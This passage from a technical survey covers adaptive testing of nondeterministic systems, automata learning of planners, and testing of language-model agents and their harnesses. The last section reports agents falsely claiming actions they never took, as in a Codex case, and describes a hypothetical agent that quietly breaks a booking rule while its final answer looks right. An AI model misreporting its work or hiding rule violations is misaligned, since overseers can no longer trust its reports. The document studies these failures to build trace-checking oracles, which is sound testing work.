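They compared this method with running every test case once and with a random walk, which picks inputs at random and accepts whatever the system does. Each visit to a node used one unit of a fixed budget, and each restart used ten. The table shows the average coverage over 100 runs at the largest budget they tried for each system.

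| System | Nodes | Budget | Each test case once | Repeated test cases | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, 4 clients | 308 | 3,000 | 60.1% | 99.6% | 27.0% |
| Reactor coolant injection | 99 | 800 | 35.6% | 97.1% | 30.7% |
| Chat, 4 clients | 65 | 2,000 | 72.4% | 98.9% | 65.8% |
| Chat, 5 clients | 161 | 10,000 | 52.1% | 91.7% | 74.8% |
| Chat, 6 clients | 385 | 20,000 | 37.0% | 49.6% | 61.5% |

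Repetition did much better than the random walk on most systems, but its advantage shrank as the chat system grew, and with six clients the random walk did better. The researchers found that the chat system then had many points with a large number of possible responses. The system soon departed from any prescribed path, which forced another restart, while the random walk could continue.

The comparison with running each test case once is less fair, because that method usually did not use its whole budget. Wang and colleagues also tried prioritizing test cases that had many uncovered nodes or that depended on few choices by the system. These refinements seldom helped on the systems in the table but did help on the largest of eight randomly generated graphs.

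The experiments don't test the worst-case theory, because none of the methods calculated the guarantee and the simulated systems responded at random rather than in ways that would hide nodes.

### When to assume a hostile system

A random system is much easier to cover than a hostile one. In the four-node example, a hostile system would never visit the fourth node. If the system instead chooses between v1 and v2 with equal probability, the tester has a 97% chance of covering all four nodes after five choices at v3.

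Worst-case reasoning makes sense when the system's builder chooses which of the allowed behaviours it shows. If a planner is allowed to pass an obstacle on either side but always passes on the left, repeating the test will never make it pass on the right. For the tester, this is the same as facing an opponent who avoids the right side on purpose. The same problem arises when one set of tests has to work for several manufacturers' planners, because each manufacturer may have made a different choice.

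Repetition is better when the outcome really varies, as with a failing brake or the order in which two messages arrive. Worst-case coverage is then far too pessimistic. If the tester wants to see how the truck behaves after a brake failure, the guaranteed coverage is zero, because the brake might work every time. But if the brake fails with probability 0.05 per command, 59 commands are enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

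In the earlier fault analysis, the opponent made the brake fail at the worst moment. Here the opponent keeps the brake from ever failing, which is the worst case for coverage because the tester then learns nothing about failures. A tester studying both faults and coverage therefore has to define "worst case" separately for each.

### The reactive planning tester

Calculating a complete strategy against every response can take too long, and choosing inputs at random can take too many steps. Vain, Kääramees and Markvardt (2012) describe a compromise in *Online Testing of Nondeterministic Systems with the Reactive Planning Tester*. The planner in their method is the tester. The system under test can be any reactive program, and their experiments used a street light controller.

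The tester starts with a state machine model of the system and marks the transitions the test should cover. Before the test, a program takes each input the tester could send in each state and finds the shortest paths from there to all the marked transitions. It turns these paths into a gain function, a formula for the value of that input. The value is higher if the input leads to more uncovered transitions or to nearer ones, and zero if it leads to none.

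During the test, the program repeats a short cycle:

1. It calculates the gain of every input available in the current state, counting only transitions that are still uncovered.
2. It sends the input with the highest gain. If several are equal, it picks one at random or takes the one it has used least.
3. It reads the system's output, works out which transition the system took, and marks that transition as covered.
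4. It stops if no uncovered transition can be reached, and otherwise starts again from the new state.

Most of the work happens before the test, so the program can choose each input quickly. If the formulas become too long, the engineer can set a planning horizon, which limits how many steps ahead they cover.

Unlike the coverage game, this method is optimistic, because the shortest path to a transition may depend on the system responding in a particular way. If the system responds differently, the tester replans from where it ended up. This works well if the system's choices vary, but against the hostile system in the four-node example, the tester would repeat the same loop forever because the missing node always seems to be one step away. The tester therefore also needs a time limit.

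The street-light controller was a hard case for random testing. Vain and colleagues modelled its start-up procedure with 31 states and 78 transitions. Eight of the states had nondeterministic transitions, and at many points a wrong step sent the controller back towards the beginning. The table gives the number of steps needed to cover every transition, averaged over 30 runs.

| Planning horizon | Ties broken at random | Ties broken by least use |
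|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44,595 | 18,345 |
| 1 | 19,725 | 18,417 |
| 5 | 1,276 | 2,261 |
| 10 | 329 | 406 |
| 20 | 305 | 319 |

With a horizon of 0 the tester doesn't plan, so the first row shows the results of the two tie-breaking rules alone. Looking ten steps ahead reduced the length of the random version's tests by more than 99%. Looking more than about 12 steps ahead made little further difference, although the most distant transition was 20 steps from the start. When the researchers removed the nondeterminism from the model, the tester needed 207 steps, so the controller's unpredictable choices made the tests about 50% longer.

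### Models with data

A state machine with a few dozen states is easy to search, but many programs also store numbers. A transition may be possible only when three counters have specific values, and listing every combination as a separate state quickly becomes impractical. Ahman and Kääramees (2012) adapted the reactive planning tester to models that also store numbers in *Constraint-Based Heuristic On-line Test Generation from Non-deterministic I/O EFSMs*.

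Before the test, their program works backwards from each target transition. It calculates which values the variables must have for a short path to lead there, and stores these conditions as constraints. If the system satisfies a constraint when the test begins, the tester follows the corresponding path. Otherwise it chooses the input that seems to bring the system closest to satisfying one. Each input's score is the squared distance through the state machine plus the square of the amount by which the variables miss their required values.

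In one example, the counters x, y and z start at 0 and must reach 10, 6 and 2. The first input can change only x. Leaving x at 0 keeps the counters a total of 18 away from their targets, for a score of 1² + 18² = 325. Raising x to 10 cuts that distance to 8 and the score to 1² + 8² = 65, so the tester raises x. It also keeps a list of earlier moves to avoid repeating them indefinitely.

This method doesn't always find the shortest test. In the counter example, it took 23 steps to reach the target when 11 would have been enough. Its advantage was clearer on a commercial telephone billing system, in which six of the variables could each have any value up to 32,000. A complete backward analysis took 4,644 seconds and found a test of 189 steps. Stopping the analysis at a depth of 10 took 95 seconds, and the tester then needed another 17 seconds to reach its target in 275 steps. Choosing the least-used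 input failed to reach the target in a reasonable time, and a standard model checker ran out of memory.

Ahman and Kääramees say that they designed the method for nondeterministic systems but that methods are easier to compare on deterministic ones. Their results are therefore better evidence that the method can handle data than that it can recover when a system takes an unexpected branch. The program may also stop trying to cover a reachable transition, so a transition left uncovered at the end of a test could still be covered in another run.

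### Strategies from a temporal-logic specification

The reactive planning tester needs a model of the system's states, but Bloem and colleagues' program needs only a specification in temporal logic, with rules such as "the two lights are never green together" and "if a car is waiting, its light eventually turns green". It uses these rules to find a testing strategy that will expose a certain kind of fault in any system built to the specification.

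They assume that the system is correct except for a fault in one output. The output might be stuck at 0, stuck at 1, or the reverse of what it should be. The fault might be present all the time, from some moment on, infinitely often, or at least once. For each output o, let o′ be the value that a correct system would have produced. The program looks for a strategy whose every possible trace satisfies

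(φ[o ← o′] ∧ δ) → ¬φ.

Here φ is the specification, φ[o ← o′] is the same specification applied to the correct value, and δ describes the fault. In words, if the system would have been correct without the fault, and the fault occurs as described, the observed behaviour violates the specification. The program first looks for a strategy that catches a fault occurring only once, because that strategy would also catch more frequent ones. If none exists, it tries the next frequency.

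For the traffic light, the strategy keeps the farm road empty until the highway light is green, so the farm road light must be red. It then puts a car on the farm road, waits for the light there to turn green and removes the car. The rules force a correct system to go through each stage and take a photograph. A system whose camera output is permanently stuck at 0 will not take one. Repeating the procedure forever also catches a camera that fails permanently later.

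No strategy is guaranteed to catch a camera output that is stuck at 0 only intermittently. Even a correct camera must be off at many steps, because the light has to turn red again before the next fast start. The fault might occur only at those steps, where it would not change the output.

The guarantee holds for every otherwise correct system and every behaviour of its surroundings, and it doesn't assume that repetition will eventually reveal each possible outcome. But the test has to run long enough, and nobody can know in advance how long that is. If a light must "eventually" turn green, no finite wait proves that it never will. Bloem and colleagues let the user decide when to stop waiting, and a run that ends too early is inconclusive.

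The assumed faults also exclude many that depend on hidden state. The earlier planner with four internal states brakes correctly unless an obstacle follows at least three clear inputs. A strategy for finding a brake output stuck at 0 could send "obstacle" at every step. It would expose a planner that never brakes, but this planner would pass because it would never receive a clear input. Bloem and colleagues recognise that a strategy can miss faults that appear only after certain inputs, and suggest generating several strategies for each output, which improves the chances of finding such a fault but doesn't guarantee it.

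### A satellite's recovery software

Bloem and colleagues tried their method on software for the Eu:CROPIS satellite. The satellite has two control units for its magnetic torquers, one of them a backup. If the active unit reports an error, the software can restart it or switch to the backup. If the backup fails too, the software puts the satellite into a safe mode, in which engineers on the ground can look for the problem.

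One of the strategies tests whether the software can enter safe mode. It reports an error from whichever unit is active, waits for the software to turn that unit off and start either the same unit or the backup, and then reports another error. The software may restart the same unit several times, but it eventually has to switch to the backup and then to safe mode. A fixed sequence of errors could not reliably bring the software to safe mode, because the specification doesn't set the number of restarts before each switch.

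To measure how well the strategies found faults, the researchers made small changes to the program, such as deleting a line or replacing "and" with "or". They kept 73 altered versions that violated the specification. A test caught an altered version if that version's outputs differed from those of the original program.

| Tests | Faulty versions caught, out of 73 | Branches of the code covered |
|---|---|---|
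| Strategies, 80 steps each | 52 | 64.8% |
| Random inputs, 100 steps | 46 | 64.8% |
| Random inputs, 10,000 steps | 69 | 85.2% |
| Random inputs, 100,000 steps | 69 | 85.2% |
| Strategies and random inputs together | 72 | 87.0% |

Random testing caught more faulty versions overall, but the strategies caught three that random testing missed even after 100,000 steps. Those faults showed up only if one unit reported an error, turned off and turned on again several times before a more serious error or a reset. Random inputs were very unlikely to produce that sequence. The one version that neither method caught had a fault in how it handled delayed commands, which the specification didn't cover.

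The strategies that took longest to calculate were the least useful. Those for reversed outputs took between about 4 and 27 hours per output and together caught only 7 of the 52 faulty versions. Those for outputs stuck at 0 took at most 20 minutes per output and caught all 52. In the worst case, the calculation time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. For a component like this one, it would be sensible to run quick random tests first and use the strategies for behaviour that random inputs rarely reach.

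### Simulated people as testers

A useful test of a system that responds to people has to include a person who behaves plausibly. *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) describes tests of a robot that hands over the four legs of a table to a human co-worker. The person asks for a leg, and the robot holds one out. It should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. Random commands seldom get that far, because the person has to do the right things in the right order before the robot stops waiting.

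The researchers modelled the person as a belief-desire-intention agent, the design described earlier for agents with hand-written plans. A second agent modelled the robot's program. The tester controlled the simulated person by choosing its beliefs, for example that it wanted three legs or was getting bored. The 38 possible beliefs can be combined in about 275 billion ways.

The researchers chose the combinations in three ways: by hand, at random within groups of related beliefs, and by reinforcement learning. The learning program earned a reward when a combination made the agents use more of their plans, and took about three hours to settle on its combinations. For comparison, they also generated tests from random commands without any agents. The table gives the results for two of the four safety and functional requirements.

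| Source of the tests | Tests | Tests that checked whether the robot released a leg to a ready person | Tests in which the robot's hand closed too near the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs chosen by hand | 138 | 91 (66%) | 12 (9%) |
| Beliefs chosen at random | 100 | 7 (7%) | 10 (10%) |
| Beliefs chosen by learning | 134 | 24 (18%) | 11 (8%) |
| Random commands, no agents | 100 | 1 (1%) | 20 (20%) |

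All three ways of choosing beliefs produced some tests that reached the highest possible code coverage, but random choice missed some branches of the program. Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that learning clearly outperforms existing approaches in coverage, variety and automation. Learning did save the work of choosing beliefs by hand, but the hand-chosen beliefs tested the release of a leg far more often and produced the only test in which the robot released one too slowly. Higher coverage didn't always mean finding more violations. Random commands covered the least code but exposed the dangerous hand movement most often.

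These tests also adapt only while the program is generating them, when the simulated person reacts to a model of the robot. The program then records the person's actions as a fixed sequence and runs that sequence against the real robot code in a detailed simulator. If the code behaves differently from the model, the test can miss its target, like the traffic-light test with a fixed departure time. The researchers planned to put the agents into the simulator so that the agents could react to the code itself.

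### What the tester has to observe

An adaptive test can respond only to what the tester sees. The methods differ a good deal in how much that has to be.

| Method | What the tester needs beforehand | What the tester must observe during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Node coverage game | A graph of the system | The current node at every step |
| Reactive planning tester | A state machine with the target transitions marked | Outputs that identify the next state |
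| Constraint-based version | The same, with variables and conditions | Outputs that identify the next state, including the variables |
| Temporal-logic strategies | A specification and the kinds of fault to look for | The system's outputs |
| Simulated people | Models of the person and the robot's program | Nothing to choose the inputs, but enough to judge the result |

Both versions of the reactive planning tester require the model to be output-observable, which means that the system may respond to an input in several ways, but each response must show which state comes next. The truck doesn't satisfy this condition, because its brake can fail unseen while it is standing still. Ahman and Kääramees note that a tester could relax the condition by choosing the best input for a set of possible states, but the calculation would take longer. As with the earlier coverage criteria, the tester may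 overestimate coverage if the model leaves out part of the planner's memory.

The temporal-logic strategies avoid this problem because they don't need to know the internal state. They are therefore the best of these methods for a planner that the tester can't look inside, provided someone can write the specification and the faults are of the assumed kind. The other methods need a model of the system's behaviour, which engineers can write for a street-light controller but seldom have for a neural network.

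## Learning a model of a planner in order to test it

Engineers who have no model of a planner can try to learn one from its behaviour. In active automata learning, a program chooses inputs, sends them to the planner and builds a state machine from the outputs. In passive learning, the program works only from previously recorded traces. Ali, Sun and Zhao (2019) point out in *Model Learning* that the main weakness of passive learning is that the model will be wrong about any behaviour missing from the recordings. An active learner can fill such gaps by running more tests, but it has to know which inputs to try.

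### Learning a planner with two states

Suppose a planner receives "clear" or "obstacle" at each step and brakes only when it receives "obstacle" twice in a row. Its designers may have wanted it to ignore single false readings. The planner has two internal states, which the tester cannot see.

The best-known active learning algorithm is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, describes a version for systems that answer every input with an output. The program fills in a table of the planner's answers, resetting the planner before each new sequence of inputs:

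| Inputs already sent | Answer to "clear" | Answer to "obstacle" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Go | Go |
| Clear | Go | Go |
| Obstacle | Go | Brake |
| Obstacle, clear | Go | Go |
| Obstacle, obstacle | Go | Brake |

It proceeds as follows:

1. It tries both inputs from the start, which gives the first row.
2. It sends one input beforehand and tries both again. The "clear" row matches the first row, so the program assumes that "clear" leaves the planner in its starting state. The "obstacle" row is different, so the planner must have a second state.
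3. It finds out where each input leads from the second state. The last two rows show that "clear" leads back to the first state and "obstacle" leads to the second state again.
4. Every row now matches one of the two known states, so the program draws the state machine.
5. It searches for a counterexample, a sequence of inputs to which the planner and the state machine respond differently.

The search finds nothing here because the model is correct. Suppose instead that the planner brakes only for the third obstacle in a row. The first three rows would then all contain "go" twice, and the program would build a model with one state that never brakes. Three obstacles in a row are a counterexample. From this sequence, the program finds that two further obstacles produce "go, go" from the start but "go, brake" after one obstacle. It adds this pair of inputs as a new column, which separates the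 two rows, and continues until it has found all three states.

### The search for a counterexample is a test

The program can compare its model with the planner only by running more tests. The search for a counterexample is therefore a conformance test with the learned model as the specification, and the model is no more trustworthy than these tests.

The earlier planner with a counter brakes for obstacles unless they follow at least three clear inputs, in which case it drives on. In L*'s first table, every row has "go" for clear and "brake" for obstacle, so L* proposes a one-state model identical to the specification. A tester who checked this model for safety would find no fault, even though the planner is unsafe.

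Random tests would probably correct the model in this case. About 41% of random sequences of ten inputs include three clears followed by an obstacle. If the fault appeared only after twenty clears, about one in 26,000 random tests of 100 inputs would expose it.

Muškardin compares several ways of searching. The W-method usually takes too much testing, and it needs a bound on the number of states, which the tester can't take from the specification because bugs often add states. Random testing takes little effort but can miss states that are hard to reach. A compromise is to visit every state of the current model, make some random moves from there, and finish with a sequence that helps to identify the state reached. In experiments on recurrent networks that recognise balanced brackets, tests guided by the model this way found counterexamples to models learned with random sampling.

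A wrong model can still help find faults. If the model contains a dangerous sequence, the tester can run it on the real planner. A crash then confirms the fault, and a different response gives the learner a counterexample. The absence of dangerous sequences in the model is much weaker evidence that the planner is safe, because it depends on a thorough search for counterexamples.

The number of queries L* needs grows roughly with the number of inputs times the square of the number of states, not counting the tests used to search for counterexamples. The speed of the system being learned often matters more. Muškardin needed about 260 seconds to learn a three-state model of software using MQTT, a messaging protocol, but about one second to learn a simulated machine with 2,000 states. For a driving planner, every query may require a new simulation.

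Resets can also take a long time. Frohme (2019), in *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences*, reduces the number of resets by choosing each input based on the previous outputs, so that a single run can tell several states apart. The runs may be longer, and some machines have no adaptive sequence that distinguishes all their states. The method still needs a reliable reset.

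### Learning probabilities from samples

Basic L* assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. If outcomes vary, the program can instead learn a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which taking an action in a state leads to each possible next state with a certain probability. Testers usually learn an MDP of the planner's surroundings, with the planner's actions as inputs.

*Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2022) describes IoAlergia, a passive algorithm that learns a model from recorded traces. It arranges the traces in a tree, where those with the same beginning share a branch, and counts how often each branch occurs. It then merges points in the tree that have the same observation and similar futures. The counts on the remaining branches give the model's transition probabilities.

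This can reveal a hidden state. In one example, a drinks machine beeps after every coin and prepares to serve either tea or coffee without showing which. The chance of coffee is 50% after one coin and 90% after two or more. The display is the same in both cases, but with enough data the algorithm will keep two separate states because the chance of coffee differs.

A finite model can't always represent everything the past reveals. With other settings, each coin cuts the chance of tea to a fifth of its previous value, from 20% to 4%, 0.8% and so on. Each coin then creates a new situation, and a finite model eventually has to merge some of them. The truck has the same problem, because every successful brake command slightly changes the odds that its brake is sound.

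### Finding dangerous situations in a learned model

Once a program has learned an MDP, it can calculate the risk of each action. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, used this to protect an agent while it was still learning by trial and error. The agent explored grids with slippery floors. At regular intervals, the program reduced the recorded traces to the details relevant to safety, learned a new MDP and calculated which actions to block. An action was blocked if

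P(safe for h steps after the action) < λ × P(safe for h steps after the best action),

where λ is a threshold that the engineer chooses.

This rule compares actions directly, so it also detects bad decisions that the earlier definition of a fault missed. For example, with any positive λ, the rule blocks the truck from staying at speed 2 when it is two cells from the wall.

The researchers report that the blocking prevented many violations as the agent explored more of the grid and the models improved. The first model had only one state and blocked nothing. The method can only guard against dangers that have already appeared in the traces, so it reduces the number of accidents during training but can't rule them out.

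A tester can use the same calculation to choose starting positions for tests. The most informative positions have both a safe action and a dangerous one, because the agent's choice there affects safety. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) searches for critical situations instead of learning a model, and uses them to test agents that play Super Mario Bros. Delta, the tool in *Learning from the Test*, also works without a model of the environment's dynamics. Learning a model may therefore be unnecessary for a tester who only wants to find failures.

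Positions and speeds are continuous, so the same state hardly ever occurs twice and there is nothing to merge. In *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023) grouped similar states to solve this problem. They started with 2,500 runs by trained agents on each of four control tasks. Their program reduced the number of measurements where necessary, sorted the states into between 128 and 512 clusters, and applied IoAlergia to the cluster sequences. It then calculated a policy from the model, tried it in the simulator, and used the new runs to improve the model. This added up to 1,250 runs per task.

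The final models had between 213 and 1,122 states. Without clustering, the program would have started with hundreds of thousands. On a simulated moon landing, the policy calculated from the best model landed successfully in 81% of runs. When the researchers selected the measurements automatically instead of by hand, the success rate fell to 35%, although the model was almost the same size. Size is therefore a poor indicator of a model's quality.

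These success rates show whether the models are good enough to complete a task. They are weaker evidence that a model is accurate in dangerous situations, because successful agents rarely enter them and so produce few examples to learn from.

The 2023 study left testing agents to future work. A conference version, *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024), used the learned models to guide tests of pairs of agents and found significant differences in how often the agents failed. Muškardin's thesis includes these comparisons for agents trained with two common algorithms, PPO and DQN, on the moon-landing and pole-balancing tasks.

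### When the model merges a safe and an unsafe state

Grouping similar states can hide the difference a safety test should find. At speed 2, the truck with the unreliable brake is safe at three cells from the wall but not at two. Brake commands fail with probability 0.05, as before. If a program puts both positions in one cluster, and nine in ten visits to that cluster are at three cells, the model will give braking a crash risk of 0.5%. The true risk is 5% at two cells and, if the truck keeps braking, zero at three.

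IoAlergia can sometimes undo this mistake, because two points in the tree may belong to the same cluster and still have different futures. Whether it keeps them apart depends on a statistical test. In its usual form, the program treats two points as compatible if, for every possible next observation,

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| ≤ √(½ ln(2/ε)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ count how often the agent took the same action at each point, f₁ and f₂ count how often the observation followed, and ε controls how strict the test is.

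Suppose two points differ visibly only in that braking leads to a crash in 5% of cases at one and never at the other. With ε = 0.005, the value in the 2023 study, the program needs about 4,800 examples of braking at each point to keep them separate. If each run supplied one example for each point, the 3,750 runs available for a task would not be enough. A more sensitive χ² test at the 0.5% level would need only about 150 examples.

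Using more clusters reduces the risk of mixing safe and unsafe states, but leaves fewer examples in each cluster. If the tester knows which measurements matter for safety, it is better to divide those finely, as the shielding study did by keeping only safety-relevant details. This does not help with dangers the tester has not thought of.

### Extracting a controller from a recurrent network

The models of the environment do not represent the planner's own memory. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) approximate that memory in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained recurrent networks on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which are MDPs where the agent sees only part of the state, and then extracted small finite-state controllers that imitate the networks.

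A controller of this kind has a finite number of memory nodes. For each combination of node and observation, it gives the probability of each action and of each next node. The planner that brakes for the second obstacle in a row is a controller with two nodes. If a model of the environment is known, a program can combine it with the controller and calculate exactly how often the controller succeeds. This is generally impractical for a recurrent network because its memory can in theory take infinitely many values.

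The researchers recorded the network's observations and actions and extracted controllers in two ways. One used a version of Alergia, the algorithm on which IoAlergia is based, with a χ² test to decide which states to merge. The other trained a second network whose memory was restricted to a fixed number of nodes. The table shows results for three problems in which the value is the probability of success. Each figure is the average of the middle half of ten training runs.

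| Problem | Original network, in simulation | Controller from Alergia | Controller from the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 1.00 | 0.98 (6 nodes) | 0.99 (3 nodes) |
| Evade | 0.85 | 0.85 (4 nodes) | 0.84 (3 nodes) |
| Drone | 0.61 | 0.58 (5 nodes) | 0.58 (3 nodes) |

A controller with three nodes comes remarkably close to the network's success rate, even though the drone problem has 520,000 states. However, a similar success rate doesn't mean that the controller makes the same decisions. Two planners can both have a 2% failure rate but fail in entirely different situations. The network's success rate is also only an estimate from 512 simulations. Even if all 512 had succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.6%.

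The imitation was worse when one policy had to work for a whole family of environments, such as trucks with different brakes, without being told which one it was in. On one large problem, the performance gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. When the second network could use continuous memory instead of a few nodes, it performed as well as the original, so the gap was caused by the limited memory rather than a failure of training.

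Hudák and colleagues treat the controller as the final product, which avoids the question of whether it matches the original network exactly. Engineers who deploy the controller can rely on the calculated success rate, provided that the model of the environment is right. The result doesn't transfer to the original network, but any dangerous sequence the controller reveals is worth trying on the network if engineers plan to deploy that instead.

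### Learning necessary steps from a few traces

All these methods need many runs, but Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, use only two to ten successful traces. They try to learn only which states every successful run must visit, rather than everything the system can do. In their experiment, an agent operated a computer through its screen, and each state was a screenshot.

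The program first merges equivalent screenshots from different traces into one graph. It compares the images using standard similarity measures and passes doubtful cases to a language model. It then finds the states that every path from the start to the successful end state passes through, which are called dominators. These are the necessary states. A loading screen that appears in only some of the traces is not one of them. A new run passes if it visits the necessary states in the right order and ends in the successful end state, whatever else it does in between.

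The researchers learned a list from three traces and used it to judge 25 other runs, of which 11 were correct and 14 had failed. All 25 verdicts were right, but by the formula for clean runs, this is still compatible with rejecting up to 24% of correct runs and accepting up to 19% of failed ones. The failures consisted of three agent errors and 11 product bugs, and the bugs all came from the same artificial defect, a missing software extension. The paper puts the accuracy of the agent's own reports at 82.2%, but no whole number of correct reports out of 25 gives that figure. The method was less successful at explaining failures, attributing 8 of the 11 product bugs to the product but only one of the three agent errors to the agent.

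A correct run can fail this test if it takes a new route, a case that was not examined separately in the experiment. Suppose a delivery truck takes the northern road in 90% of correct runs and the southern road in the rest. The chance that every training trace shows the northern road is 73% with three traces and 35% with ten. When that happens, the program will list the northern road as necessary and reject every delivery by the southern one.

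The method can also miss a necessary step. Suppose the truck must check its brakes before it leaves, and it does so before loading in one trace and after loading in another. If the program merges the matching states, the graph will contain a path that goes through loading to departure without a brake check. No run took this path, but because it exists, the brake check no longer dominates the end state, and a truck that skips the check will pass.

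The more serious problem for safety testing is that the method allows any extra states. A truck that hits a parked car on the way and still delivers its load would pass, because it visits every necessary state in the right order. The learned list can show that a run left out part of the job, but the tester still needs a separate oracle to detect what must never happen.

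## Planners built on language models

A language model only produces text, so it can serve as a planner only if other software, called the harness, carries out what it writes. The harness works in a loop, first sending the model a context that contains the task, the instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to edit a file. If the reply is a tool call, the harness interprets it, makes the call, adds the result to the context and starts again. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that this loop can go on for hundreds of steps.

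The harness can be a large program. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) puts the harness of OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, at more than 196,000 lines of code. The harness controls which tools the model can use, what happens after an error and which parts of a long history are kept. A tester who changes the harness is therefore testing a different planner, even if the model is the same.

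### What varies and what stays hidden

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from the probabilities it has computed. Always taking the most probable token doesn't remove all the variation, because servers process many requests together and rounding errors depend on how the requests are grouped. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the run may then differ.

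| Source of variation | What can change | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The tokens that the model draws | Reduce the randomness or set a seed, if the provider allows it |
| Serving system | Rounding errors, or the model itself after an update | Record the model version and repeat the tests after a change |
| Tools | Results, errors and response times | Replace the tools with simulated ones |
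| Web content | The pages that the agent reads | Use saved copies |

Updates are a particular problem because they can invalidate earlier test results without the tester knowing. *AgentAssay* gives the hypothetical example of an agent that sends 93% of customer requests to the right department on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, because the provider changed the model without notice.

The model keeps nothing between calls, so most of the planner's memory is the text in the context. A tester who controls the harness can read, save and restore this text. But there are far too many possible contexts for a complete test suite based on a state bound. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context that holds 100,000 of them, the number of possible contexts has about half a million digits.

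If the model runs on the provider's servers, the tester can't see other parts of the state, including the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes to produce each token. The provider may also add instructions to the context or shorten it, and may show only a summary of the model's reasoning.

### Bugs between the model and the harness

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* began with 32,373 issue reports from two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. Filtering left 3,037 bugs that involved a call to the model and had attracted enough discussion to analyse. Two of the researchers read these reports and found that 255 of the bugs (8.4%) depended on a particular response from the model.

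The table shows what the model did in these cases and how often the outcome was a silent error, in which the agent appeared to work normally but produced a wrong result.

| What the model did | Bugs | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an instruction | 67 | 54 |
| Gave a tool an unexpected argument | 62 | 9 |
| Replied in a format the harness did not expect | 49 | 19 |
| Took a valid action that the harness could not handle properly | 23 | 1 |
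| Made a false statement about its work or the user's device | 20 | 18 |
| Returned an empty reply | 12 | 3 |
| Produced or retrieved too much text for the context | 11 | 4 |
| Used the name of a tool or argument that did not exist | 11 | 0 |

Silent errors were the most common symptom, with 108 cases. In the rest, the agent crashed, displayed an error message, repeated the same action or stopped responding. The true share of silent errors is probably higher, since unnoticed bugs go unreported. The 8.4% is a share of bug reports rather than a failure rate, because the researchers didn't know how many runs had succeeded.

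The same model behaviour can have different results in different harnesses. When the model gave a tool an unexpected argument, 11 of the 12 LangChain cases ended in a crash. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model and lets it try again, so 13 of its 29 cases became retry loops.

One Codex bug appeared only in long runs. After the agent had edited several files, the harness shortened the context and left out any mention of the edits. The agent then made a new plan as if it had just started. Short tests would never trigger this bug, just as tests of three inputs could not trigger the fault in the planner that counted clear inputs.

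Users and developers often disagreed about where such bugs should be fixed. Developers merged a change to the harness in 62 cases and blamed the model in 39. In the other 154, they either took no clear position or didn't respond. When Codex overwrote one user's changes to a file, the user suggested that the harness should check the file's version first, but a developer replied that the problem had to be solved in the model. A safety tester can record a failure without deciding where it should be fixed.

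### Checking the trace instead of the answer

Silent errors are hard to find because the final answer looks right. In another Codex case, the agent claimed to have started a program, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic. It had no permission to use the necessary tools, and the harness recorded no such calls. The researchers therefore recommend oracles that compare an agent's claims with the trace. For example, if the agent claims it ran the tests after its last edit, the oracle can look for a test command after that edit.

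A trace can also reveal unsafe behaviour that the agent doesn't mention. Suppose an agent has to book a delivery truck without changing other customers' bookings. It moves someone else's booking to make room, finds a better slot and moves the booking back. The final answer and timetable are correct, but the trace shows that the agent broke the rule. Checking the trace only works if the harness records every action that matters. If the agent runs a program that changes the bookings, the trace may show only that the program ran.

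Huo and colleagues argue for testing these traces, which they call trajectories, as a routine part of development. Many teams already record them, but usually in separate monitoring software, where people inspect them by hand instead of automating their checks as tests. The article is a position paper and reports no new experiment, but it cites an earlier study, co-written by Pan, of tests in open-source agent projects. Only about 7–8% of those tests concerned security, performance or other requirements beyond the agent's basic function.

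The article also describes correctness as "distributional rather than point-valued", because two runs can produce different answers that are both acceptable. The tester has to define what is acceptable and measure how often the agent achieves it. This definition can be simpler for a safety rule than for the whole task. For example, there may be thousands of acceptable ways to arrange a delivery, but none of them involves changing another customer's booking.

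Engineers can test how the harness handles a particular reply by replacing the model with a program that always gives that reply. The test then gives the same result every time, as long as the tools do too. It doesn't show how often the real model would give that reply, so it can't replace repeated runs of the whole agent. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) combines such stand-in programs with recorded traces and automatic checks.

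### Generated oracles for robots

Writing a separate check for every step of every task takes a lot of work. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write the checks for robots that run on vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements.

Test suites for such robots usually check only the final state. A robot told to store a bottle in the fridge passes if the bottle is there at the end. MANGO splits the task into opening the fridge, picking up the bottle, putting it inside and closing the fridge, then writes a check for each step using simulator functions, such as one that tests whether a door is open. Some of its models propose the checks, and others criticise and judge them.

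MANGO produced 340 of these oracles, of which 303 could run. Over 2,814 simulated runs, their verdicts matched those of the hand-written checks 91% of the time. The researchers also watched videos of 336 failed runs and found that the oracles had correctly identified the first failed step in 78% of them.

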